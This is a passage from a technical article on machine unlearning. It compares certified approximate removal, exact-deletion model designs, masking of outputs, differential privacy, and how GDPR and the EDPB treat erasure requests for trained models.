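Here C is the largest slope the error on one record can have, γ limits how quickly the curvature can change, and every feature vector has a length of at most 1. The first inequality holds because the miss is at most the length of the step times the change in curvature along it, and that change is at most γ(n − 1) times the length. The second holds because Δ is at most 2C and the penalty alone gives the loss a curvature of at least λ(n − 1), so the step is no longer than 2C/(λ(n − 1)). The bound shrinks as the dataset grows because each record then has less effect on the weights.

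### Hiding the residual with noise

Guo and colleagues hide the residual by adding a random term to the loss L(w) before training. They draw a random vector b, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and minimize L(w) + b·w. This tilts the loss in a random direction and moves its lowest point.

Suppose the update leaves a gradient residual u. Then the slope of L at w⁻, plus b, equals u. Moving u to the other side gives

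∇L(w⁻; D′) + (b − u) = 0.

So w⁻ is exactly the model that retraining would produce with the random vector b − u in place of b. If u is small compared with σ, the two vectors are almost equally likely, and someone who reads the weights can hardly tell whether the operator updated or retrained. Deletion-as-control uses a similar argument, in which a different random choice would produce the same memory.

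With normally distributed noise, the (ε, δ) guarantee holds as long as the length of u is at most

σε/c, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

This is the removal budget.

### Spending the budget

To remove a second record, the program takes another Newton step, which leaves the first residual in place and adds a new one. The two may point in different directions and partly cancel, but the proof adds their lengths to cover the worst case. After T removals, the total is at most T times the bound for one removal.

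Before each removal, the program adds the new bound to a running total. If the total would exceed the budget, the program retrains from scratch on the remaining data with a new random vector. Go's rule for rebuilding a hash table is similar.

Take a logistic regression, for which C = 1 and γ = 1/4, with n − 1 = 1,000,000, λ = 0.01, σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Then

c = √(2 ln 15,000) ≈ 4.39,

budget = 10 × 1 / 4.39 ≈ 2.28,

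bound per removal = 4 × ¼ × 1² / (0.01² × 1,000,000) = 0.01.

The budget covers 228 removals, and the 229th triggers retraining. The number is sensitive to the settings:

| Change from the example | Bound per removal | Budget | Removals before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 2.28 | 228 |
| Ten times as many records | 0.001 | 2.28 | 2,280 |
| Noise σ of 1 instead of 10 | 0.01 | 0.228 | 22 |
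| Penalty λ of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 1 | 2.28 | 2 |

An operator who wants more removals can raise the noise or the penalty, but raising either too much makes the model less accurate.

The 228 is a worst case. The formula assumes that every deleted record pulls on the weights as hard as possible and that all of the curvature comes from the penalty. Most records pull less, and the remaining data add curvature of their own. Guo and colleagues therefore derive a second bound from the step the program actually takes:

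γ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ · ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖,

where X is the matrix of remaining records. In a test on handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case one, and the budget covered correspondingly more removals. The true residual was much smaller still, so even this bound makes the operator retrain earlier than necessary.

Under the second bound, removing some records uses more of the budget than removing others. Among the digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s used the most and typical ones used the least. A tombstone, by contrast, takes up one slot whatever key it replaces. If people with unusual records ask for deletion more often than others, the operator will have to retrain sooner than expected from the dataset average.

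Unlike tombstones, Newton steps are also less precise when records are removed in a batch, because the program computes the curvature only once for the whole batch. Removing m records in a single step multiplies the worst-case bound by about m². In the example above, a single batch could contain at most 15 records, whereas 228 could be removed one at a time.

### Speed and accuracy in the experiments

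Guo and colleagues tested certified removal on four tasks. The times for a removal and for retraining were:

| Task | Removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 3s from 8s (MNIST) | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| Classifying photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (SST) | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| Reading house numbers (SVHN) | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

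For the scene photographs, the model could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining, so the retraining time averages only about a hundredth of a second per removal. But accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Guo and colleagues call this a small drop, though it means about 46% more errors. The noise and the penalty are added during training, so every user gets the less accurate model even if nobody ever asks for deletion.

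### The same rule for graphs

*Scalable and Certifiable Graph Unlearning* (Yi and Wei, 2024) applies the budget rule to graphs, such as a network of papers linked by citations. The model mixes each paper's features with those of the papers near it, then applies a linear classifier. Deleting one link therefore changes the features of other papers, much as deleting a key can leave its neighbors in the wrong slots. Earlier certified methods recomputed the features of the whole graph after each request, which took almost as long as retraining.

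ScaleGUN, a graph unlearning method, updates features only near the deletion and allows a small error in them. On a graph with 111 million papers and 1.6 billion links, it removed 5,000 random links in 20 seconds, while retraining took 1.91 hours. Another test on the same graph removed 10,000 links chosen to affect accuracy. The model updated with ScaleGUN was then 59.15% accurate, and a retrained model was 59.26% accurate.

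The feature error takes up part of the budget but does not accumulate across removals. On a smaller graph, Yi and Wei removed 100 links one at a time at different levels of precision. At the coarsest settings, the feature error left so little of the budget that the program retrained after every removal. At the finest settings, it never retrained, and a removal took 0.9 seconds instead of more than 3. Setting the precision slightly too low can therefore eliminate the whole benefit of fast updates.

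### Updates that correct earlier errors

The total error in Guo and colleagues' method grows because each step accounts only for the record being deleted. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* studies Newton steps that use the current slope of the loss on all the remaining data. That slope reflects any error left by earlier deletions, so each new step corrects that error too.

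One to three such steps per deletion keep the error below a fixed tolerance, even after a constant fraction of the dataset has been deleted. The number of steps depends on whether the operator may keep an unpublished model without noise, and on whether the guarantee covers each published model separately or the whole series. A test of the strictest case deleted 300 of 1,200 records one by one. At the last deletion, the distance between the noisy published model and the retrained one started at about 3,300 times the tolerance. The first step reduced it to 139 times the tolerance, and the final model's distance was about 3% of the tolerance. If the allowed steps are not enough, the program continues with ordinary training on the remaining data until the slope is small enough. In another test, this happened in 14 of 3,000 deletions.

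These updates remove the need for periodic retraining, so they are closer to eager repair than to a tombstone. In the strictest case, the noise still grows with the square root of the number of deletions the guarantee must cover.

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, keep the noise bounded by changing the comparison. They compare the current model with the one that would exist if the latest person to leave had never taken part but all earlier deletions had still happened, rather than with one retrained without any of the deleted records. Each person gets the same kind of guarantee, and earlier deletions do not count again.

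They tested this on handwritten digits from 2,480 people, 100 of whom asked for deletion in turn. Exact retraining took 200 training steps per request and kept accuracy at about 88%. Their method averaged 87.4% with 51 steps and 81.0% with five.

The separate guarantees do not add up to a guarantee that the model is close to one retrained without everyone who left. They also fail when one request leads to another, for example when colleagues leave a service together. Benarroch and colleagues showed this by splitting one artificial user's records into eight requests and certifying each separately. Someone reading the final weights could detect that the user had been in the data about three times as well as the certificate allowed. The operator has to recognize related requests and treat them as one, which may be difficult if users do not say why they are leaving.

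### Models without a single lowest point

All the guarantees so far apply to a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point and at least some minimum curvature everywhere. The argument for the budget depends on this shape because the minimum curvature keeps the Newton step short, and the single lowest point means a small remaining slope puts the model close to the retrained one. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) relaxes the condition somewhat, to any uniformly convex penalty, but its examples are still linear models.

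A neural network's loss has many low points, and the slope can be almost zero at weights far from any that retraining would reach. A small gradient residual is therefore a poor measure of how much of the deleted record remains. Guo and colleagues list this among the open problems of their method. Yi and Wei ran ScaleGUN on a small neural network, where it took about 10 seconds instead of more than two hours. It was nearly as accurate as retraining but had no guarantee.

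Defenders of the approach reply that many systems need certified removal only in their last layer. Developers often take a large network trained on public data, freeze it, and train a linear model on the features it produces. If nobody can ask for the public data to be deleted, only the linear model has to change. Guo and colleagues use this setup in their scene and film-review tests, and *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) uses it too, fitting the noise to the record being removed.

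If the network learned from private data, updating the last layer leaves the deleted record's influence on every other layer. Guo and colleagues therefore train those layers with differential privacy, so that no single record affects them much. In the house-number test, at an ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. The test allowed for only ten removals. The reply is convincing for a company that adapts a public model to its customers, but much less so for the public model's developer if people ask for their data to be removed from that model.

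A second approach adapts the Newton step. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes adding a constant to the curvature in every direction, so that the step behaves as if the loss were bowl-shaped near the current weights. According to *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025), its proofs should extend to some networks if deletion leaves the lowest point within the same bowl-shaped region. This condition is plausible when only a few ordinary records are deleted, but an operator would have to show that it holds for their network.

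### Noisy fine-tuning

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes no assumptions about the shape of the loss. The method first shrinks the weights if they exceed a set size. It then trains for a few steps on only the retained data, limiting the size of each change and adding noise to it. With each step, the noise makes it harder to tell which model the process started from. Once the unlearning guarantee holds, ordinary training resumes to recover accuracy.

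On a network with 20,000 weights that classifies small photographs, this method reached 40% accuracy in 10 passes over the data, while retraining took 18. The advantage was smaller at 50% accuracy, which took 23 or 24 passes, compared with 30 for retraining. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows, because it adds noise to every weight.

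Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, ran the method on a larger image classifier. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 further training steps. They trace part of the problem to the guarantee, which covers every starting model, including one with random weights. If a few noisy steps from the trained model reliably gave an accurate result, the guarantee would require the same steps to give a similar result from random weights, which would be a new, faster way to retrain. So a method with this guarantee cannot be both accurate and much faster than the fastest retraining.

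To avoid this, a fast update has to use the fact that the original model is already close to the retrained one. For linear models, one can prove this closeness from the curvature of the loss. Dolgova and Stich instead measure it by training ten pairs of networks that share their random choices but differ in their data, and recording how far apart the two networks in each pair end up. They add only enough noise to cover that distance, one block of weights at a time. When they deleted a whole class of photographs, the update took 0.85 minutes and reached 83.4% accuracy on new images, while retraining took 46 minutes and reached 86.1%.

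The certificate is then only as reliable as the measured distance, and the operator has to repeat the measurement if the kind of deletion changes substantially. The ten pairs also require twenty training runs, so the method saves time only if one measurement serves many requests. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) reports a similar dependence on reuse. Its method first estimates what the model's outputs should be after deletion, then uses that estimate for every request. Over eight requests of 1,000 photographs each, a version with a fast estimate took 461 seconds in total, while retraining each time took 9,854. A version that trained additional models to make the estimate took longer than retraining, even over all eight requests.

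## The view that models should be built so that exact deletion is cheap

The Newton step and similar updates start from a model whose training has already mixed the records' effects together. Other researchers prefer to change the training so that each record affects only a small, known part of the model. In their view, operators only have to choose between leaving traces of a deleted record and retraining the whole model because developers built the model without deletion in mind.

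Hash tables offer a precedent for designing for easy deletion. Linear probing needs tombstones because a key can occupy another key's home slot. In separate chaining, each slot instead points to a list of all the keys whose home is that slot. The program can delete a key by removing it from its list, without moving other keys or breaking searches, so the table needs no tombstones. But the lists take extra memory, and lookups jump between memory locations more often, even if nobody ever deletes anything.

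### Models that store records as entries

The model closest to a hash table is a nearest-neighbor model, which keeps its training records. To classify a new case, it finds the most similar records and takes a vote among their labels. Deleting a record gives exactly the model that training without it would have produced.

Language models can work partly in this way. *SILO Language Models* (2023) describes a model trained only on permissively licensed text. Legally riskier text is kept in a separate datastore that the model uses when predicting each word, and producers of that text can opt out by having it removed. Without the datastore, the model did well on the kinds of text it had trained on but fell short on others. Adding the datastore closed much of the gap with a model trained on unrestricted data.

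Many companies use a simpler arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a store for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the language model's prompt. The store represents each document as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Comparing a question with every vector would be slow, so large stores use an index, where deletions again leave tombstones.

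HNSW, a common vector index, links each vector to some of its near neighbors. A search follows these links toward the question's vector. Removing a vector would cut the search paths that run through it, much as emptying a slot does in linear probing, so systems often mark the vector as deleted instead. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia articles into ChromaDB, a popular vector database, and deleted 500. The database stopped returning them, but all 500 vectors remained in the index file. In a test on 98 biographies, a program that turns vectors back into text recovered 25.5% of the people's names from deleted vectors.

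Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest encrypting the vectors and destroying the key when someone requests deletion. The operator has to make sure the key itself is gone. An ordinary delete command in SQLite, a widely used database program, only marks the key's row as free space, so someone could still recover the key.

Even removing the vector completely may leave a trace in the links. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ghost Echoes* that inserting a record changes the links among its neighbors, and that deleting it generally doesn't restore the links that would exist without it. This resembles the displacement of B and C in the eight-slot table. Their experiment is weaker evidence. They deleted the best match, measured how far the average of the top five search results moved, and found that rebuilding the index did not eliminate the movement. But deleting the best match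 always lets another record into the top five, so even a perfect deletion would move the average.

These indexes offer much the same options for deletion as a hash table. *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?* (2025) compares marking, physical removal and rebuilding, and proposes choosing among them based on the accuracy required. *SVFusion* (2026) describes a system that marks deleted vectors, repairs the links around them, and runs a larger clean-up in the background once the share of deleted vectors passes a threshold such as 20%.

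However, tombstones in a hash table slow searches without changing their results, while an HNSW index without maintenance also becomes less accurate. According to *MERIT* (2026), stale links take up places in a search's candidate list, so the search misses more of the true nearest neighbors. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) reports a test that removed 80% of the points in small steps, in which accuracy fell fastest when no links were repaired.

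### Models that use the data only through sums

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that their method puts a layer of sums between the training data and the learning algorithm, which uses only the sums. To delete a record, the program subtracts the record's share from each sum and recomputes the model.

The averaging model is the simplest case, since it needs only a total and a count. A basic spam filter also works this way if it stores how many spam messages and how many ordinary messages contain each word. Deleting a message then lowers a few counts by one.

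Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, needs two sums. With a single feature φ and target y, they are

G = Σ φ² and B = Σ φy,

and the weight is w = B / (G + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 2 and the records (φ, y) are (1, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 5). Then G = 6, B = 12 and w = 12/8 = 1.5. Deleting the third record subtracts 1 from G and 5 from B, which gives w = 7/7 = 1. Retraining on the first two records gives the same weight. With many features, G and B become matrices, but the program still only has to subtract and solve.

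Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why this method does not extend to neural networks. It works if the required sums are known before training begins. Neural network training also adds up contributions from records at each step, but those contributions depend on the current weights, which depend on all the earlier sums. Correcting the first sum after a deletion would change the weights at the second step, so the stored second sum would no longer apply. The resulting error can grow without limit unless training takes only a few steps.

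### Written networks

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, extend the use of sums to a longer procedure that also makes choices. They call their models "written" because formulas set the weights, with no gradual training. They build an image classifier in four stages:

1. Write: 544 hand-designed filters, which respond to edges and colors, and a fixed random projection turn each image into 1,024 numbers. This stage uses no training data.
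2. Fit: ridge regression finds the weights that turn these numbers into a score for each class.
3. Select: the program tries several penalty strengths and keeps the one that does best on a set of validation images.
4. Augment: the model labels a pool of unlabeled images with its own best guesses, and the program fits the weights again with those images included. It repeats this for several rounds.

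Subtraction handles the second stage. The third and fourth stages are harder because they select the highest-scoring option, so a small change in the weights can change the result when scores are close. If one image in the pool gets a new label, the next round fits different data, and the change can spread.

The program could avoid missing any flip by repeating everything, but that would be slow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead calculate which decisions could flip. Let Δ be the change in the weights after a deletion, and let ‖Δ‖ be the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For an image with feature vector φ, the gap between any two class scores can change by at most

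√2 · ‖φ‖ · ‖Δ‖.

The margin of an image is the gap between its two highest scores, divided by ‖φ‖. If the margin is greater than √2 · ‖Δ‖, the image must keep its label. For example, if ‖Δ‖ is 0.01, the threshold is about 0.014. An image with a margin of 0.2 then keeps its label, but the program has to check an image with a margin of 0.005, because its label might change. After correcting the labels for one round, the program computes the new weights and applies the rule to the next round.

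With eager repair in a hash table, the program also only has to check as far as the next empty slot. But the images that need checking can be anywhere in the pool, so the program has to store a margin for every image.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They started with 1,000 labeled and 44,000 unlabeled images and made 240 deletion requests. Each time, the update selected the same penalty and gave the same 132,000 labels over three rounds as a complete rerun, and the weights differed by no more than 6 trillionths. Across this test and those on two other datasets, the update matched retraining in all 2,400 requests, up to rounding error. The checks were necessary because hundreds of labels per round changed in the models with hand-designed filters.

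The procedure makes no random choices after the first stage, so it remains exact even if people decide what to delete after seeing the model. Some other exact methods stop being exact in that case. Suppose a developer builds the features from randomly chosen training images, and someone who can identify those images deletes only other ones. The update keeps all the chosen images, whereas retraining would make a new random choice. Updating and retraining then produce models with different distributions, even though each update seems to follow the method correctly.

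The stored sums take the same space however many images there are, but the checks also need the features and margins of individual images, which took up to 1.14 GB. The operator has to remove the deleted person's entries from this store too. Exactness also does not hide the deletion from someone who has both the old and the new model.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. The hand-designed filters give 49.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and labeling the extra images lowers this to 45.5%. An ordinary neural network in the same paper reaches 92.7%. Replacing the filters with DINOv2, a large pretrained network that stays frozen, raises accuracy to 98%. But DINOv2 was trained on other images, which the guarantee does not cover, so this design does not currently combine high accuracy with a guarantee for every weight.

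### Training on separate shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) for ordinary neural networks. The developer splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by majority vote. A record can influence only the model for its own shard, so a deletion requires retraining only that model.

Slices reduce the work further. Suppose a shard has four slices. The program trains on slice 1 and saves the weights, continues on slices 1 and 2 and saves them again, and so on. If someone deletes a record from slice 3, the program goes back to the weights it saved after slice 2 and repeats only the last two stages without the record. It also has to discard the weights it saved after slice 3, since the record influenced them.

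The isolation has to hold at every stage, including the vote. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training another model to decide how much weight each vote should get, but it improved accuracy only modestly and might need retraining after a deletion. The isolation also has to hold when records are assigned to shards. A hash function computes a key's home slot from that key alone, so deleting A cannot change where B belongs, and random assignment to shards has the same property. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* that grouping similar records together lacks this property, because removing one record can change the groups.

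With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on two simple tasks, classifying shoppers' purchases and reading house numbers. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it lost 19.45 points of top-five accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right class is among the top five guesses. Each model was trained on only a twentieth of the photographs, so it had few examples of each class, and combining the models' votes could not make up for that. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the accuracy loss on complex tasks to about 2 points, but again the guarantee does not cover the pretraining data.

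Exactness here means matching what retraining the sharded system would give. It does not guarantee that the sharded system matches a single model trained on all the data, and on ImageNet users would have noticed the difference even before any deletions.

### Adapters for language models

For a large language model, retraining even one shard can take a lot of computation, and *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that all the shard models have to run for every answer. Recent methods therefore keep one model frozen and train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to it.

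*Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) describes a system that stores a separate adapter of about 2 to 5 MB in each user's directory and keeps user-specific information out of the shared parts. The operator deletes a user's data from the model by deleting that user's directory. This is nearly as simple as removing an entry from a table, but the model cannot use what it learns from one user to help another.

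Adapters can also learn from many people's data. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S3T, a method that assigns slices of data to layers of the network. S3T trains the last layer's adapter on slice 1, the next layer's on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If someone deletes a record from slice 3, S3T switches off the adapters that used slice 3 and keeps the rest.

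A deletion from slice 1 would make all the adapters useless, so S3T trains several versions with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the best remaining version is 2-3-4-1 with its final adapter switched off, which still uses slices 2, 3 and 4. If a deletion from slice 2 follows, the best remaining version uses only slices 3 and 4. The operator retrains from scratch only when no shard has a usable version left.

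Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models this way on a set of instructions and compared them on eight benchmarks with versions fine-tuned the ordinary way. The 13-billion-parameter model scored within 1.3 points of its ordinary version on each benchmark. The largest loss for any model was 3.3 points, on a test of truthfulness.

S3T is described as exact because no active adapter has seen a deleted record. But switching off a slice also removes every other record in it, which retraining would have kept. If exact deletion means matching the result of retraining on all the remaining data, S3T is exact only after the full retraining. A hash table could not delete this way, because searches for the other keys would fail, whereas a model that loses some extra records may only become a little less accurate.

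Kuo and colleagues return to sums. They fine-tune a copy of the model on each person's data, add up the resulting changes to the weights, and keep only the total:

merged model = original model + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₜ,

where τ₁ is the change from the first person's data. To delete that person's data, the program fine-tunes the copy again, recomputes τ₁ and subtracts it. This requires the deleted data to be available one last time, so an operator who has already erased the file cannot do it. The computation must also give exactly the same τ₁ as before, which requires the same random choices, software and hardware.

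Many people's changes interfere with one another when they are added together. In a test with 200 fictional authors, the merged model did no better at questions about them than a model without fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues' method, SIFT-Masks, reduces the interference by choosing a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight before training. Each person's data may change a weight only in the chosen direction, and the system stores a list of the weights that changed. When it answers for that person, it applies the sum of everyone's changes only to the weights on that list. With SIFT-Masks, the model gave the correct answers a probability of 99%.

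Because the signs do not depend on anyone's data, deleting one person's data leaves everyone else's list valid. The lists for 500 people take about 16 times as much storage as the model. The method works best when people's data differ a lot. On questions from a programming forum, where people's data have much in common, it performed worse than a single model fine-tuned on everything.

These adapter methods remove fine-tuning data but leave the original model unchanged. Separating data during large-scale pretraining is harder, though *FlexOlmo* (2025) reports some progress. Each data owner starts from the same public model and trains a separate part, called an expert, for 50 billion tokens (pieces of words). In a version with four datasets, the combined model averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks. Comparable models trained jointly averaged 46.3 with half the data, and 51.5 with all the data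 and twice the compute. An owner could withdraw its data from such a model by removing its expert, but deleting one person's records from several owners' data would still require another method.

### Random forests that postpone their repairs

A random forest classifies a record by taking a vote among its decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the record, such as whether a patient is over 50. At each branching point, or node, training chooses the test that best separates the classes among the records that reach that node. Deleting a record can change which test is best, and then the whole branch below that node may be wrong.

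*DYNFRS* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a random forest that handles deletion with little immediate work. The system uses each record in only a tenth or a fifth of the trees. Each node considers a limited number of randomly chosen splits and keeps counts for each, so the program can update the splits' scores by subtracting the deleted record from the counts.

To delete a record, the program follows the record's path down each tree that used it and updates the counts. If the best question at a node stays the same, the program moves on to the next node. If the best question changes, the program deletes the branch below, tags the node and stops. Later deletions that reach the tag also stop there, since the program must regrow that branch anyway.

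The program repairs a tagged node only when a query reaches it. It chooses the best question for the remaining records, removes the tag and tags the two nodes below. It then does the same at whichever of the two the query visits, and continues until the query gets its answer. If the missing branch had three levels of questions, a full repair would choose seven, but the program chooses only three to answer one query and leaves the other four until later queries reach them.

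Wang and colleagues prove that deletion in DynFrs is exact. The method also loses little or no accuracy. In a comparison that included an ordinary random forest, the version that uses each record in a fifth of the trees had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on six of nine datasets. Restricting where each record is used seems to reduce accuracy less in DynFrs than in SISA because random forests already benefit from differences among their trees.

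DynFrs shows that two distinctions are easy to confuse. Lazy and eager describe when a program does the work. Approximate and exact describe the result. All four combinations are possible:

| | Exact result | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | Repairing a hash table at the moment of deletion, or subtracting a record from stored sums | Taking a Newton step for each request |
| Lazy | Regrowing a DynFrs branch when a query needs it | Saving up requests and taking one Newton step for the batch |

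A tombstone is a form of lazy deletion, in which lookups are correct immediately and a later rebuild finishes the clean-up. An approximate update can be complete as soon as it runs and still leave some of the deleted data's influence in the model, which only retraining would remove. Pairing tombstones with approximate updates therefore treats a delay in clean-up as if it were an error in the result.

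Delaying repairs still leaves evidence in memory. A tag on a DynFrs node shows that the data reaching that node changed, although the change may have been an added record rather than a deleted one. Until queries have cleared the tags, DynFrs would fail a standard that covers the whole stored state, even though its predictions already come from correctly repaired paths.

A system can postpone deletion work without giving outdated answers only if it knows which repairs each answer depends on. An operator who saves deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining also postpones the work, but the old model keeps using the deleted data until then. DynFrs avoids this because a query follows a single path through each tree and reaches every tag that affects its answer. Wang and colleagues note that neural networks do not fully share this property. In an ordinary neural network, most of the weights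 can contribute to every prediction, so the first query after a deletion would require nearly all of the postponed work.

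## The view that hiding an item's influence is enough, and what tests find behind it

Removing one record's influence from a neural network can mean changing nearly every weight, so some researchers and privacy professionals conclude that operators should usually leave the weights alone. They judge a deletion by how the model behaves afterwards, which operators can control with less time and computation than it takes to change the weights.

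### Changing the input instead of the model

Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026), in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, call this goal functional forgetting. The model keeps its weights but stops acting on what it learned from the deleted data. They have in mind systems that cannot wait for retraining, such as fraud detectors that run around the clock and certified medical systems that cannot be retrained each time a patient withdraws consent. A mask applied only to certain inputs also avoids the damage approximate updates can do to unrelated answers.

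Their method, ERASE, works on classifiers. Suppose a model sorts photographs into broad categories such as "insect", and the operator wants it to stop recognizing cockroaches but go on recognizing other insects. Before any request arrives, the program works out, for each training photograph, which way to shift each pixel so that the model's error grows. It averages these shifts over all the photographs of each kind. To hide cockroaches, it combines two averages into one pattern,

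p = a · (cockroach direction) − b · (direction for other insects),

and tunes only the numbers a and b. Adding the first direction makes cockroaches harder to recognize, and subtracting the second makes other insects easier to recognize.

The model first classifies each photograph as usual. If the answer is "insect", the program adds the pattern to the photograph and the model classifies it again. The program keeps any other answer.

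One test used photographs of 200 kinds of things in 40 categories. The table gives each method's average accuracy, in percent, after hiding one kind. The last two methods change the weights.

| Method | Hidden kind | Other kinds in its category | All other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| ERASE | 14.6 | 68.8 | 82.8 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on retained data | 10.5 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
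| DELETE | 0.0 | 9.2 | 34.0 |

DELETE hid its target completely but ruined the rest of the model. ERASE hid less and did almost no damage outside the affected category.

It was weaker in the test most like a personal deletion request. A model recognized activities such as walking from wearable sensors, and the operator wanted it to forget one person. Its accuracy on that person's movements fell only from 97% to 76%.

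Low accuracy is also a questionable goal. A model retrained without one person's data would probably still recognize that person's walking, because it has learned from other people's. If a model fails on one person and nobody else, the failure is a clue to who asked for deletion, much as a tombstone can be. The mask leaves other evidence too. The stored pattern comes from the deleted data, and the second classification takes extra time, which an outsider may be able to measure. Chakrabarti and Baranwal acknowledge the timing risk and limits to what the method can hide from someone who has the weights.

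### Deleting the source data and leaving the model

Many privacy teams do even less to the model. Kota describes the usual practice in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, an article for the professional association IAPP. The team deletes the person's data wherever the company stores it and excludes the person from all future training, but does not retrain models that have already learned from the data.

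Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, argues that a company can guarantee and audit exclusion today, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough for legal compliance. Retraining would also do little for the person, whose influence is spread over billions of weights. The argument has three conditions:

- The original training was lawful.
- The request comes from a single person.
- Evaluation shows that the model is not memorizing or leaking data.

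If any of them fails, Kota says, the company should consider retraining after all. Kota adds that the position has not yet been tested in enforcement.

In hash table terms, the company removes the key from the list for the next rebuild but does not mark its slot, so the key stays visible until then. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third condition. Kota accepts that models can memorize particular examples, so a small average influence does not protect everyone equally. An evaluation also detects only the kinds of leaks it tests for.

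### Training so that no record matters much

Differential privacy proves a bound on each record's influence instead of only claiming that the influence is diluted. The developer limits how much any record can affect training and adds random noise, so that the distribution of trained models is already (ε, δ)-close to what retraining without that record would produce, before anyone asks for deletion. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* proves that a company which trains a model this way and then deletes the dataset can ignore later deletion requests and still satisfy deletion-as-control.

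Differential privacy limits each item's influence before any deletion request arrives, while masking hides an influence that the model still has. The limit applies to the weights as well as the outputs, so someone who obtains the model file learns little about any one person from it.

A service that keeps adding data needs a stronger property, called pan-privacy under continual release. It requires that both the program's internal memory and the series of models it publishes reveal little about any person. The model can then stay about as accurate as one trained on everyone who ever joined, no matter how many people leave.

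The same approach can apply to one part of a system. In an example from *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, a public phone directory also publishes weekly counts of how many people used it. When someone leaves, the operator removes their listing from a history-independent table but leaves the counts unchanged, because they are already differentially private.

The guarantee weakens as the group grows. With an ε of 0.1, including one person changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.11, apart from the small allowance δ. For 50 people, ε becomes 5 and the factor can reach about 148. If many people leave, the model may therefore differ greatly from one retrained without them.

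The noise also lowers accuracy, severely in the house-number test of certified removal. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) proposes a way to recover some of that accuracy. The developer makes a randomized, protected version of the training data. After a deletion, the developer may build the next model only from this protected version and the original records of people whose data was not deleted. More fine-tuning on those originals makes the model more useful but takes longer.

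Differential privacy has no equivalent for hash tables. A lookup for A has to give one answer if A is in the table and another if it isn't, so A's influence on that lookup cannot be small. Differential privacy suits models because they are supposed to learn what many records have in common.

### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent and there is no other legal basis for using the data. It has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. The article does not mention trained models, so its effect on them depends partly on whether their weights count as personal data.

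The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024 at the Irish authority's request. It considers a model anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant (EDPB, 2024). The first is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and the second is that queries could produce such data, intentionally or not. A filter on outputs addresses only the second risk, while differential privacy can help with both.

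The legal position also depends on how the company obtained the data. Velli (2024) notes that people can request erasure under Article 17 if a company processed their data unlawfully. In that case, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, authorities can go beyond fines and might order the company to erase some or all of the dataset or to retrain the model. So the EDPB treats retraining as something a regulator could reasonably demand.

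The UK's Information Commissioner's Office is more flexible and lets an organization put data "beyond use" if it cannot delete them immediately, as with records in a backup. The organization must not use the data to make decisions about anyone or give other organizations access to them. It must also keep them secure and commit to deleting them when it can.

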